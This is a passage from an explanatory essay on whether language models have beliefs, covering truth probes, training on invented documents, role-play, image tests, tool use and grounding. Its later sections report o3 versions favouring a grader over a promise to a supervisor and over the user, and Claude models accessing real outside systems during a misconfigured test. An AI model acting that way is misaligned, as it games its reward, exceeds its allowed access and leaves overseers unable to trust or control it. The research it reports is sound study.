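| Cakes bake at 450°F, after training on thousands of false documents | no | no | yes | yes |
| An aether carries light waves, from a model playing Charles Darwin | no | no longer | yes, in that role | yes |
| Light needs no aether, for a model trained only on text from before 1900 | yes | not then | no | probably no |
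| Staakess is in Marbate (both invented) | no such places | no | no | a guess |

### Probable wording

In their early work on Llama 2, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether truth probes were only detecting probable wording. They collected text that made no factual claims, some of it ending in a word the model gave a high probability and some in a word it gave a low one, and trained a probe to separate the two. That probe was much worse at sorting true statements from false ones than probes trained on factual statements. Negated statements also helped distinguish truth from probability. After "Paris is not in", models of that generation tended to give *France* a higher probability than *Australia*, so the false sentence was more probable. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences could still classify it as false.

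This rules out the crudest explanation, that a truth direction only measures how expected a sentence is. The direction could still track what people commonly believe, since their writing implies that Paris is not in Australia even though few of them write that sentence.

Better test sets won't easily fix this, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Researchers can only label claims whose truth is settled, which excludes much of economics and philosophy and everything about the future. Nearly all settled truths are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe may have learned one of those properties instead of truth.

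### Training a model on false documents

Researchers can also supply the wrong text themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, one at a time, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents from that world. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. After training, the model used most of the claims without being reminded of them. The researchers tested this by checking, for example, whether it assumed the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

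To look inside the model, the researchers trained a truth probe on answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to pairs of statements, each containing a false claim and the fact it replaced. They counted a success only if the probe scored the false claim as true and the fact as false. This happened for most claims, but not for the most absurd ones.

An inverted probe is weak evidence of belief by itself, because a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) had the same effect for most claims. But the prompted model often dropped the claim under pressure. The model trained on documents usually kept it, even when the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Extra reasoning made almost no difference in a similar test on Qwen3-32B.

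For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, using the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
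|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | no |
| Event before the data ended | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | in 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | mostly yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | mostly yes |

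The Indonesian case isn't surprising, since the model had no other information about it. The golf case matters more, because the new documents overrode earlier training text that contradicted the claim.

Even if a probe detects a false claim, the model may not reject it. The false documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems.

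The claims that failed contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text containing it. This is likely because the real law is connected to orbits, tides, satellites and many worked exercises, whereas little else depends on one golfer's career. On this reading, the effect of training on a new claim depends on how well the claim fits everything else the model has learned. That makes the model resist false claims about gravity, because the rest of the text about gravity is right, but it would also make the model resist true claims on any subject where most of the text was wrong.

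*Social Priors* covers a subject on which the model had learned less that could contradict the new documents. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3-32B, each on a different set of matched documents about why people use AI assistants. In one set most users wanted to help others, in another to exploit them, in a third to advance their own careers and interests, and in the last just to finish the task. Using sentences about cities and Spanish vocabulary, the researchers found a truth direction in the original model. Along that direction, each version scored the claims in its own documents as more true than the competing claims, and the pattern held when the claims were negated. The four accounts of what most users want can't all be right, so the direction followed the documents here.

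### Speaking in character

Models also assert falsehoods when they play a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of an era. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an aether carries light waves. They also wrote 120 false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

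They put probe scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the statement's score, F is the average for ordinary false statements and T is the average for true ones. A typical falsehood therefore scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. They compared three kinds of training:

| Training | Rise in score of false claims | Model defends them when challenged | Model reasons from them |
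|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on answers in character changed the model's answers but hardly changed the probe's score. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model usually retracted claims like the existence of the aether, often while staying in character. When a claim was both true and believed at the time, the model defended it in 65% of cases, so it didn't retract every claim that was challenged. These results are good evidence that the probe doesn't just detect the answer the model is giving.

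These results may seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts inverted a probe's output, and those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose conversations did the same. The difference may be because those prompts and conversations argued for false claims or gave examples of them, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character, and the model had to infer what the character believed.

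The experiment is weaker evidence that the representation follows truth rather than consensus, because modern writers also reject the aether, and a model's training text contains far more of their work than of Darwin's contemporaries'. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. They trained another probe to separate claims the characters would have believed from those they would have rejected, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. This makes it less likely that the truth probe was detecting what the character would say, although the angle between two probes is a poor guide to how they behave.

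Longer character training had a clearer effect. This training used a written account of the character's outlook and the model's descriptions of itself in character. It raised the scores of false claims from the character's era and made the model more likely to deny modern truths.

The medical training is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects. The probe scores in the table are for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people who committed them, while the behavioural results cover a wider range of false claims. The probe scores rose even though the training was about medicine. The representation moved away from both the facts and what people usually write, although the training included no documents that argued for the false claims.

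### Neither true nor false

So far the model has had some information about each claim, right or wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third state for claims it has no information about. If K is the information a model acquired in training, they classify a statement φ as follows:

- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds

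The thresholds ζ and ξ set how much support is enough. Because this definition concerns evidence rather than facts, a model trained on everything ever written about France would still have to classify "The number of trees in France is even" as "neither", although the statement is either true or false.

One study tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so the models could not have learned whether they were true. Ordinary two-way probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. A three-way probe that examined every token in a sentence, not just the last, separated the three kinds better and also worked better on new subjects. So when a two-way probe gives a high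 score to an unfamiliar claim, the model may not represent the claim as either true or false.

Because the names were invented, the third signal may mark words absent from the model's training data rather than missing information about a claim. A real town whose name appears in that data but whose location does not would be a better test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts that emerged after a model's training data ended.

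They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. A simpler explanation may account for part of this. Suppose the average activations for true, false and neither formed an equilateral triangle. The direction separating true statements from the other two kinds would then be 120 degrees from the direction separating false statements from the other two, so their cosine would be −0.5 instead of −1. But true and false would still lie at opposite ends of a straight line, with "neither" off to one side.

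### Four standards for a belief

Whether any of these states counts as a belief depends on the standards a belief must meet. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four, each of which a state can meet to some degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Truth directions do well on short factual statements, but truth and consensus agree in those cases. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that a state be reasonable given the model's evidence. They point out that someone who controls the training text could deceive the model about everything, as Descartes's demon deceives a person. They preferred accuracy, partly because it is easier to test and partly because true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds. Experiments with false documents have made reasonableness easier to test, since the researchers know exactly what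 evidence they added. Accepting the golf story after training on 40,000 documents about it looks like a reasonable mistake.

Coherence requires a statement and its negation to get opposite verdicts, and two statements with the same meaning to get the same verdict. The truth direction in *Social Priors* handled negation well. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity did badly on coherence because it relied on the law in one setting and called it false in another. Like entailment, coherence can't identify truth by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of truth in a particular other possible world, which obeys the same logic as truth in this one.

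Uniformity requires the same method of reading the model's internal state to work on every subject. Probes' earlier failures on negated sentences were weak evidence against uniformity. Better training sentences have largely fixed those failures, but probes still have trouble with long sums and with claims about which the model has no information.

A model uses a state only if it relies on that state when it produces its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true and checking whether the model then called it false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped the model just before the word that would make a sentence true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the activation along a truth direction and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random word of the same length. At the strongest setting, the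 difference was 0.44 standard deviations for their own probe's direction and 0.16 for the simpler direction obtained by subtracting averages.

This shows that the direction affects the next word, but belief should also affect longer reasoning. Sturgeon and colleagues have some evidence of a link, though it is only a modest correlation. Their models defended about 7% of the false claims that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe, and about 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. It is also hard to test whether a model uses the direction as a belief, because beliefs don't determine behaviour by themselves. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform.

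For short statements on familiar subjects, then, some models have states that go a good way towards meeting all four standards. But a state that followed common belief could meet them too. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so an untrue belief is defective. By that standard, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F may have a defective belief, as would a person with a misprinted cookbook. A state that follows the text can still be a belief, but following the text affects how far anyone should trust it.

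### Learning from what others say

People also learn most facts from testimony. Most people have never measured the speed of light or visited Australia's parliament, but we still say they have beliefs about both. A model that accepts what thousands of consistent documents say arguably does what any trusting reader would do.

Testimony can even help a model track the truth. If Australia moved its government to Melbourne, reporters would write different stories, and a model trained on those stories would have a different internal state. That state would depend on the fact through the reporters, as a newspaper reader's belief does. Forged documents break this connection for both the model and the reader.

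The comparison is less convincing for correcting mistakes. People judge their sources, and models do something similar. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training text by how often a claim appears, or by favouring sources that look trustworthy. People also compare a claim with what they already know, and training seems to have a similar effect with claims about gravity. But a person who doubts a recipe can test it by baking the cake. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium they had found in patients' stomachs, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach.

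A model trained only on text can discover that a writer was wrong only if other text in its training data reveals the mistake. Sometimes that is enough. Einstein, for example, developed special relativity from theories and results that others had published, without doing experiments of his own.

### Models with a cut-off date

Models trained only on old text let researchers test whether a machine can do the same. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700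 to 1913.

The first difficulty is keeping later text out of the training data. Old books come with modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps, and some files carry the wrong date. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation, and the larger version contains some information about the Second World War. Training such a model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern information. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's replies, and acknowledge that this influenced Talkie's behaviour. To avoid this problem, Luo and colleagues took TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words.

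Both teams checked the cut-off by measuring the models' surprisal, in bits per byte, on descriptions of historical events. The less probable a text is under a model, the higher its surprisal. Surprisal rose for events after the cut-off, while in Luo and colleagues' test it stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, shows why this rise doesn't prove that the cut-off held. In models of older text, surprisal was higher for records of later years whether or not the training text stopped in 1840, and even when a model's training collection included the history used for the test. Because surprisal measures only probability, it also can't show whether a model would accept a claim on reflection.

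A better test is to ask for something the old text lacked. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked for new ones. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, though larger ones did better. Their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The prompt had already supplied nearly all of that answer.

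Old physics texts were sometimes wrong as well as incomplete. The training corpus of the model *GPT-1905* includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but nothing on special relativity or the photon. A related model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained on text published before 1900 and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. Its task was to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It scored 0.58 on its developer's test, and a later version scored higher.

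These scores don't show that the old text was enough. The reward may have carried modern knowledge into the model, since somebody had to decide which explanations to reward. The questions also supplied the observations that contradict the old theory. A model that answers them well has learned to revise its physics when given contrary evidence, which is easier than detecting a problem from the books alone.

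## What images, tools and feedback add

A system with a camera or a laboratory instrument doesn't have to rely on a writer to notice a mistake. If the problem with language models is that they have no contact with the world, giving them contact should fix it, and developers have been doing more of this for several years. Leading models now accept images, run searches and execute code, and part of their training rewards them for succeeding at tasks. A full solution would have to connect a model's internal states to things in the world and make those states change when the facts differ from what people usually write.

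### Pictures as neighbours of words

One common way to train a model on images uses pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and training adjusts both so that they can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. Word2vec learned from the same kind of task with pairs of words, and the same arithmetic applies. If one caption in 1,000 mentions a zebra, but half the captions of a certain kind of striped picture do, then that kind of picture and the word *zebra* co-occur 500 times as often as chance predicts, which is a PMI of about 9 bits. *The Vector Grounding Problem* therefore describes this training as distributional semantics across two media, in which a picture and a piece of text get similar vectors because they tend to occur together.

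A photograph that appears alongside a word still differs from the other words around it, because light from the photographed object produced it. It can therefore record details that the photographer missed and the caption leaves out. A picture of a five-legged dog shows the fifth leg even if the caption is only "my dog".

A model may have firm expectations before it processes any pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that developers often train a language model on text alone and attach a network for images afterwards, although some mix text and images from the start. A model trained the first way learns from text that dogs have four legs before it gets any pictures of dogs.

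Training on images may also do little for the way a model handles words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) used short programs that draw pictures, and measured how well a model's vectors for the code lined up with a separate image model's vectors for the finished drawings. Models trained on images did about as well as their text-only counterparts, and they weren't significantly better at a task that involved counting shapes. The models, which include Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, are no longer recent, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on images "pictures" what it reads.

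### Neither pixels nor a body

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On its account, training on text can already connect a model's states to things in the world. Images aren't sufficient because a model that takes in pixels might represent only patterns of pixels. A robot body isn't sufficient either, because if a language model passes instructions to a separate program that moves the arms, the movement doesn't affect what the language model's states refer to.

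In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer robots more interesting. Google's Gemini Robotics and similar models train jointly on images, language, and the robot's joint positions and movements. Training keeps some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. If a state represents a cup as ten centimetres to the left of its actual position, the robot's hand will miss the cup, regardless of what people have written about cups.

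Ma and Narayanan (2026) go further in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, arguing that a system could be intelligent without a body. They define intelligence as having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They cite language models as proof that prediction needs no grounding. They argue that the other three do need it, because an agent has to tell better situations from worse ones and find out what its actions change, but that a digital environment can provide this grounding. Their example is a program that has to earn a certain sum of money online in a fixed time, helped by a person who follows its instructions but contributes no ideas. The program could sell software fixes, see which work pays best and do more of it.

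The example is useful for the question of truth because the program's bank balance, though it arrives as text, isn't a remark by someone who may be repeating a common belief. If everyone online wrongly says that a certain kind of software sells well, the balance still stays at zero. The argument is less secure as a claim about intelligence because it depends on the definition, and someone who thinks intelligence includes a feel for physical objects would choose a different one. Ma and Narayanan accept that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also count human ratings of a model's answers as grounded feedback, which seems too generous because raters can share a misconception.

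### The fifth leg

Experiments with altered pictures test whether seeing an image changes a model's answers. Vo and colleagues used an image generator to give birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, then asked five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs. All five were right every time about unaltered pictures of the subjects the researchers tested, but they were right only 2.12% of the time about animals with an extra leg. Across seven kinds of image, including logos, flags and chessboards, they averaged 17.05%, and about three-quarters of all answers were the familiar number or another answer the researchers had predicted bias would produce.

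Newer models do better, but still not well. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
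| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. On altered pictures, 77% of the models' mistakes were the normal count for that animal or object, whereas mistakes from poor counting alone would be spread over several numbers. The models also missed removed parts more often than added ones. Guo et al. (2026) likewise found in *MissingBench-Verified* that models often report an essential part as visible after someone has removed it.

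The comparison slightly favors people, because the human score comes from a majority vote among 25 people per picture. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning in the main test, but switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

Replacing *parrot* with *animal* in the question made almost no difference, so the word itself seems to contribute little to the usual answer of "two legs". Blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped somewhat, which suggests that recognizing the animal in the picture partly triggers that answer. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant parts of the picture also helped, by 3.3 points, even though it added no information, so some of the evidence needed for the right answer was already inside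 the model.

These results show that a model can have the relevant fact in its input and still answer with what is usually true. They don't show that the models' words fail to refer. An answer of "four" to a picture of a five-legged dog is a false answer about that dog, and a person who glanced at the picture might give it too.

Altered pictures would also make a good test of truth directions, because the sentence "This dog has four legs" can stay the same while its truth changes with the picture. A difference between the two cases couldn't be explained by what people usually write about dogs. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) partly addresses this. It scores the attention heads of a text model (the components that move information between tokens) for truthfulness, then transfers the scores to versions of the model fine-tuned to process images. This provides evidence about whether the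 same components matter in both versions, but not about whether a truth direction reverses when a dog in a picture is given an extra leg.

### A worker at a safe distance

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, looked inside two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, for a simpler property than truth. The models had to classify building-site scenes as hazardous or safe, using 355 pairs of pictures. In one picture of each pair, a worker stands close to an excavator, and in the other the same worker stands well clear of it.

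Probes could tell near from far in the models' activations, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91. But Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified all of them that way. Zhou separates a model's hazard score S into two main parts:

S = b + Δ × r + ε

Here r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if not, Δ is how much nearness adds to the score S, b is the average score of a far scene, and ε is the remaining variation. The model answers "hazardous" when S is above zero. Suppose b is 2 and Δ is 1. A near scene then scores about 3 and a far one about 2, so the model ranks them correctly but answers "hazardous" for both.

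The large b came mostly from having a worker and an excavator in the same picture. Removing the worker cut Qwen's rate of hazard warnings to 11%. Adding a worker anywhere raised the hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker close to the machine for Qwen, and 3.2 times as much for InternVL. Texts and pictures that combine workers with excavators are presumably often about safety, so ordinary co-occurrence seems to explain this result.

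A cautious safety system should raise some false alarms, since missing a real danger is worse, but one that warns about every scene is useless to a site manager. Zhou also partly fixed this problem by making the answer depend on the model's own internal representation of near and far. Qwen then classified 58% of safe scenes correctly, up from 36%, while detecting the same share of real hazards. Raising the alarm threshold worked less well.

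### How far a measurement should move a belief

A model with tools can gather information beyond what it is given, by searching for a document, running a calculation or ordering a measurement. How much it should revise its answer based on the result depends on its prior confidence and the tool's reliability.

Suppose a model holds a claim with 90% confidence because most of its training text agrees with it. An instrument that is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, then gives the result "false". Out of 1,000 such claims, 900 would be true and 100 false. The instrument would wrongly reject 45 of the true ones and correctly reject 95 of the false ones. So among the 140 rejected claims, 45 are true:

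P(true, given the reading) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

The model should now treat the claim as probably false, but not certainly. Its probability should fall from 90% because of the instrument's reading, but stay above 5% because the text the model had read supported the claim. A second, independent reading of "false" would lower the probability to about 2%.

The same instrument should lower a belief held at 99.9% only to about 98%. Heeding evidence can therefore mean keeping a belief despite the latest evidence against it. Stubbornness is hard to diagnose from behaviour alone, because how far a belief should move depends on how strongly it was held beforehand, which the researcher has to measure or supply.

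*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that all the models it tested updated their beliefs less than the theorem requires, though larger models followed it more consistently. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally still violated the theorem when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning and the ability to run code, they came close to the correct probabilities, even in problems with no exact formula. In one test, set in an invented world of proteins, a model had to work out a protein's class from a series of experiments. The researchers gave it the starting probabilities and made up the names, so nothing it had learned in training could compete with the results. The test shows that current models can work out how far to update their beliefs, but not whether they do so when the evidence contradicts something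 they have read thousands of times.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models real scientific hypotheses and up to 16 pieces of evidence. It measured changes in their estimates in decibans, or ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. The 95% instrument's reading is worth about 13 decibans. After all 16 pieces, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved furthest towards the truth, by an average of 4.37 decibans, and Claude Opus 5 had moved least, by 1.39. Those shifts would raise a 50% estimate to about 73% and 58%. A small shift may mean that a model responds too little to evidence, or that its initial estimate already reflected the research being summarized, so Opus 5 isn't necessarily the worst reasoner.

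### When the tool and the memory disagree

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked models the same questions twice, allowing only memory the first time and only tools the second. These are four of the seven models, all now old, with each figure given as a share of all questions:

| Model | Answers conflict | Tool right | Memory right | Both wrong |
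|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

When the two answers conflicted, trusting the tool would have worked well for GPT-4o and very badly for QwQ. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, but a model can pick the wrong tool, enter the wrong numbers or misread the result. The calculation above should therefore use the tool's reliability when a particular model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried several existing remedies, including warning the model about misinformation and giving it extra documents, but none resolved the conflicts effectively.

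Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran a stricter test on newer systems by changing the evidence. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, each with a data file that contained the answer. For each question they made two altered files, one without the crucial evidence and one with evidence for a different answer. They gave a model credit only if it answered correctly with the original data, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

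Agents based on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. By the stricter standard they scored 41%. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, because it was "the only option left". The answer was biologically correct but not based on the data.

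An agent that trusts the textbook over the data can be reasonable. If a file suggests that a well-known marker gene is active in the wrong cells, a biologist might suspect a labelling error, and a prior belief of 99.9% would justify that suspicion. But the sensible response would be to report the problem, and the questions were about the data supplied. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Evidently the agents could analyse the data, but their knowledge of the named genes interfered.

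Agents sometimes fail to use the evidence they have. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule. It retrieved a list of 20 candidates, which included the right one, and then guessed without consulting the list. Another agent proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and still submitted the structure as its final answer.

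### Proof without perception

Mathematics has the clearest example of a tool that can override both the model and everything written on a subject. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 and rejects any attempted proof that 2 + 2 = 5, however confidently it is written. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems and produced versions of the proofs that Lean checked. Their training text couldn't have contained those proofs, because nobody had written them.

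The correctness of such a proof doesn't depend on what the model believes or what most mathematicians expected. It doesn't depend on perception either, since the checker has no sensory input and only manipulates symbols, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. So a system doesn't need sensory contact with the world to get beyond what people usually write.

The proof checker verifies that a formal statement follows from certain axioms, but people still have to make sure that the statement expresses the problem they had in mind. A valid proof also does not settle whether the model's symbols refer to numbers. A system can therefore gain a reliable test of correctness without any new connection between its symbols and things. By contrast, the models that miscounted legs had a picture of the animal but did not use it reliably.

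Most subjects have nothing like Lean. No program can check by fixed rules whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a search engine returns pages that people wrote. A search can still correct a model's mistake if it finds better sources than the training data, such as the Australian parliament's website, but not if every source it finds repeats the mistake.

### Rewards for being right and rewards for approval

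Tools can also supply feedback during training. If the reward comes from a proof checker, or from running a program to see whether it works, training strengthens whatever leads to proofs that pass the checker and programs that work. If the reward comes from a judge's approval, training strengthens whatever leads to approval. If the judge is mistaken about 10% of the questions, a model that always gives the true answer gets 90% of the possible reward, while one that always gives the answer the judge believes gets all of it.

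Automatic checks narrow this gap but don't always close it. A program can pass every test in a suite and still be wrong in a case that nobody tested. A model might also learn a more general strategy than solving the tasks, which is to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell such a model from an honest one by its behaviour.

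Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. Like Slocum and colleagues, they trained models on invented documents. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. They then tested both copies in a situation where completing the task meant breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model guided only by what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference.

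They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader far more closely, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. In another example, a user asked for an odd number while accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version disregarded the user. The researchers tested unfinished versions of an older model, so the exact rates don't carry over to models that people use. The more worrying finding is that the preference for the grader tended to grow during training.

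Feedback may therefore fail to ground a model's states in the subject of the task. *The Vector Grounding Problem* implies that if training favoured some of o3's states because they carried information about the grader, those states are about the grader. They would be connected to something real in the world, but not to what the developers intended.

### Evidence that the surroundings are real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, they were connected to the real internet.

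Signs that the environment was real accumulated as the models worked, but some models disregarded or misread them. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a full replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the transcript, it usually continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

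Some of this might look like ordinary updating from a strong starting belief. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees five independent signs that are each three times as common on the real internet as in a simulation. Together they multiply the odds in favour of the real internet by 3⁵, or 243, so the model's confidence that it is in a simulation should fall to about 29%. A model that explains away each sign before looking at the next one will stay at 99%. If the simulation were a perfect replica of the internet, it would produce the same signs as the real one, and no number of them should change the odds. But a perfect replica is very unlikely, so a model shouldn't start out 99% sure that it is in one.

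Anthropic's follow-up tests suggest that a strong starting belief wasn't the only problem. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the rest of the conversation, were much more likely to conclude that they came from a real system. This comparison isn't conclusive, because those copies also lacked the context that had made a simulation seem plausible. Anthropic got better evidence by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then re-running it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

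Anthropic at first took the models' statements at face value and thought they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote. Its examination of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggests that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. If so, part of the failure was a mismatch between what the model represented and what it said and did, as with the excavators.

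These incidents are hard to explain if language models lack only contact with the world. Unlike Harnad's dictionary reader, who could never get from symbols to things, these models sent commands to actual computers, received replies and changed what was on them. On any causal account of reference, their reasoning about a server was about that server, so the claim that it was simulated was false rather than meaningless. Such contact can determine what a state is about, but it can't make the system weigh evidence properly. More contact may not help either. Zhou improved Qwen's warnings without giving it sharper pictures, by tying its answers to a distance that its activations already encoded.
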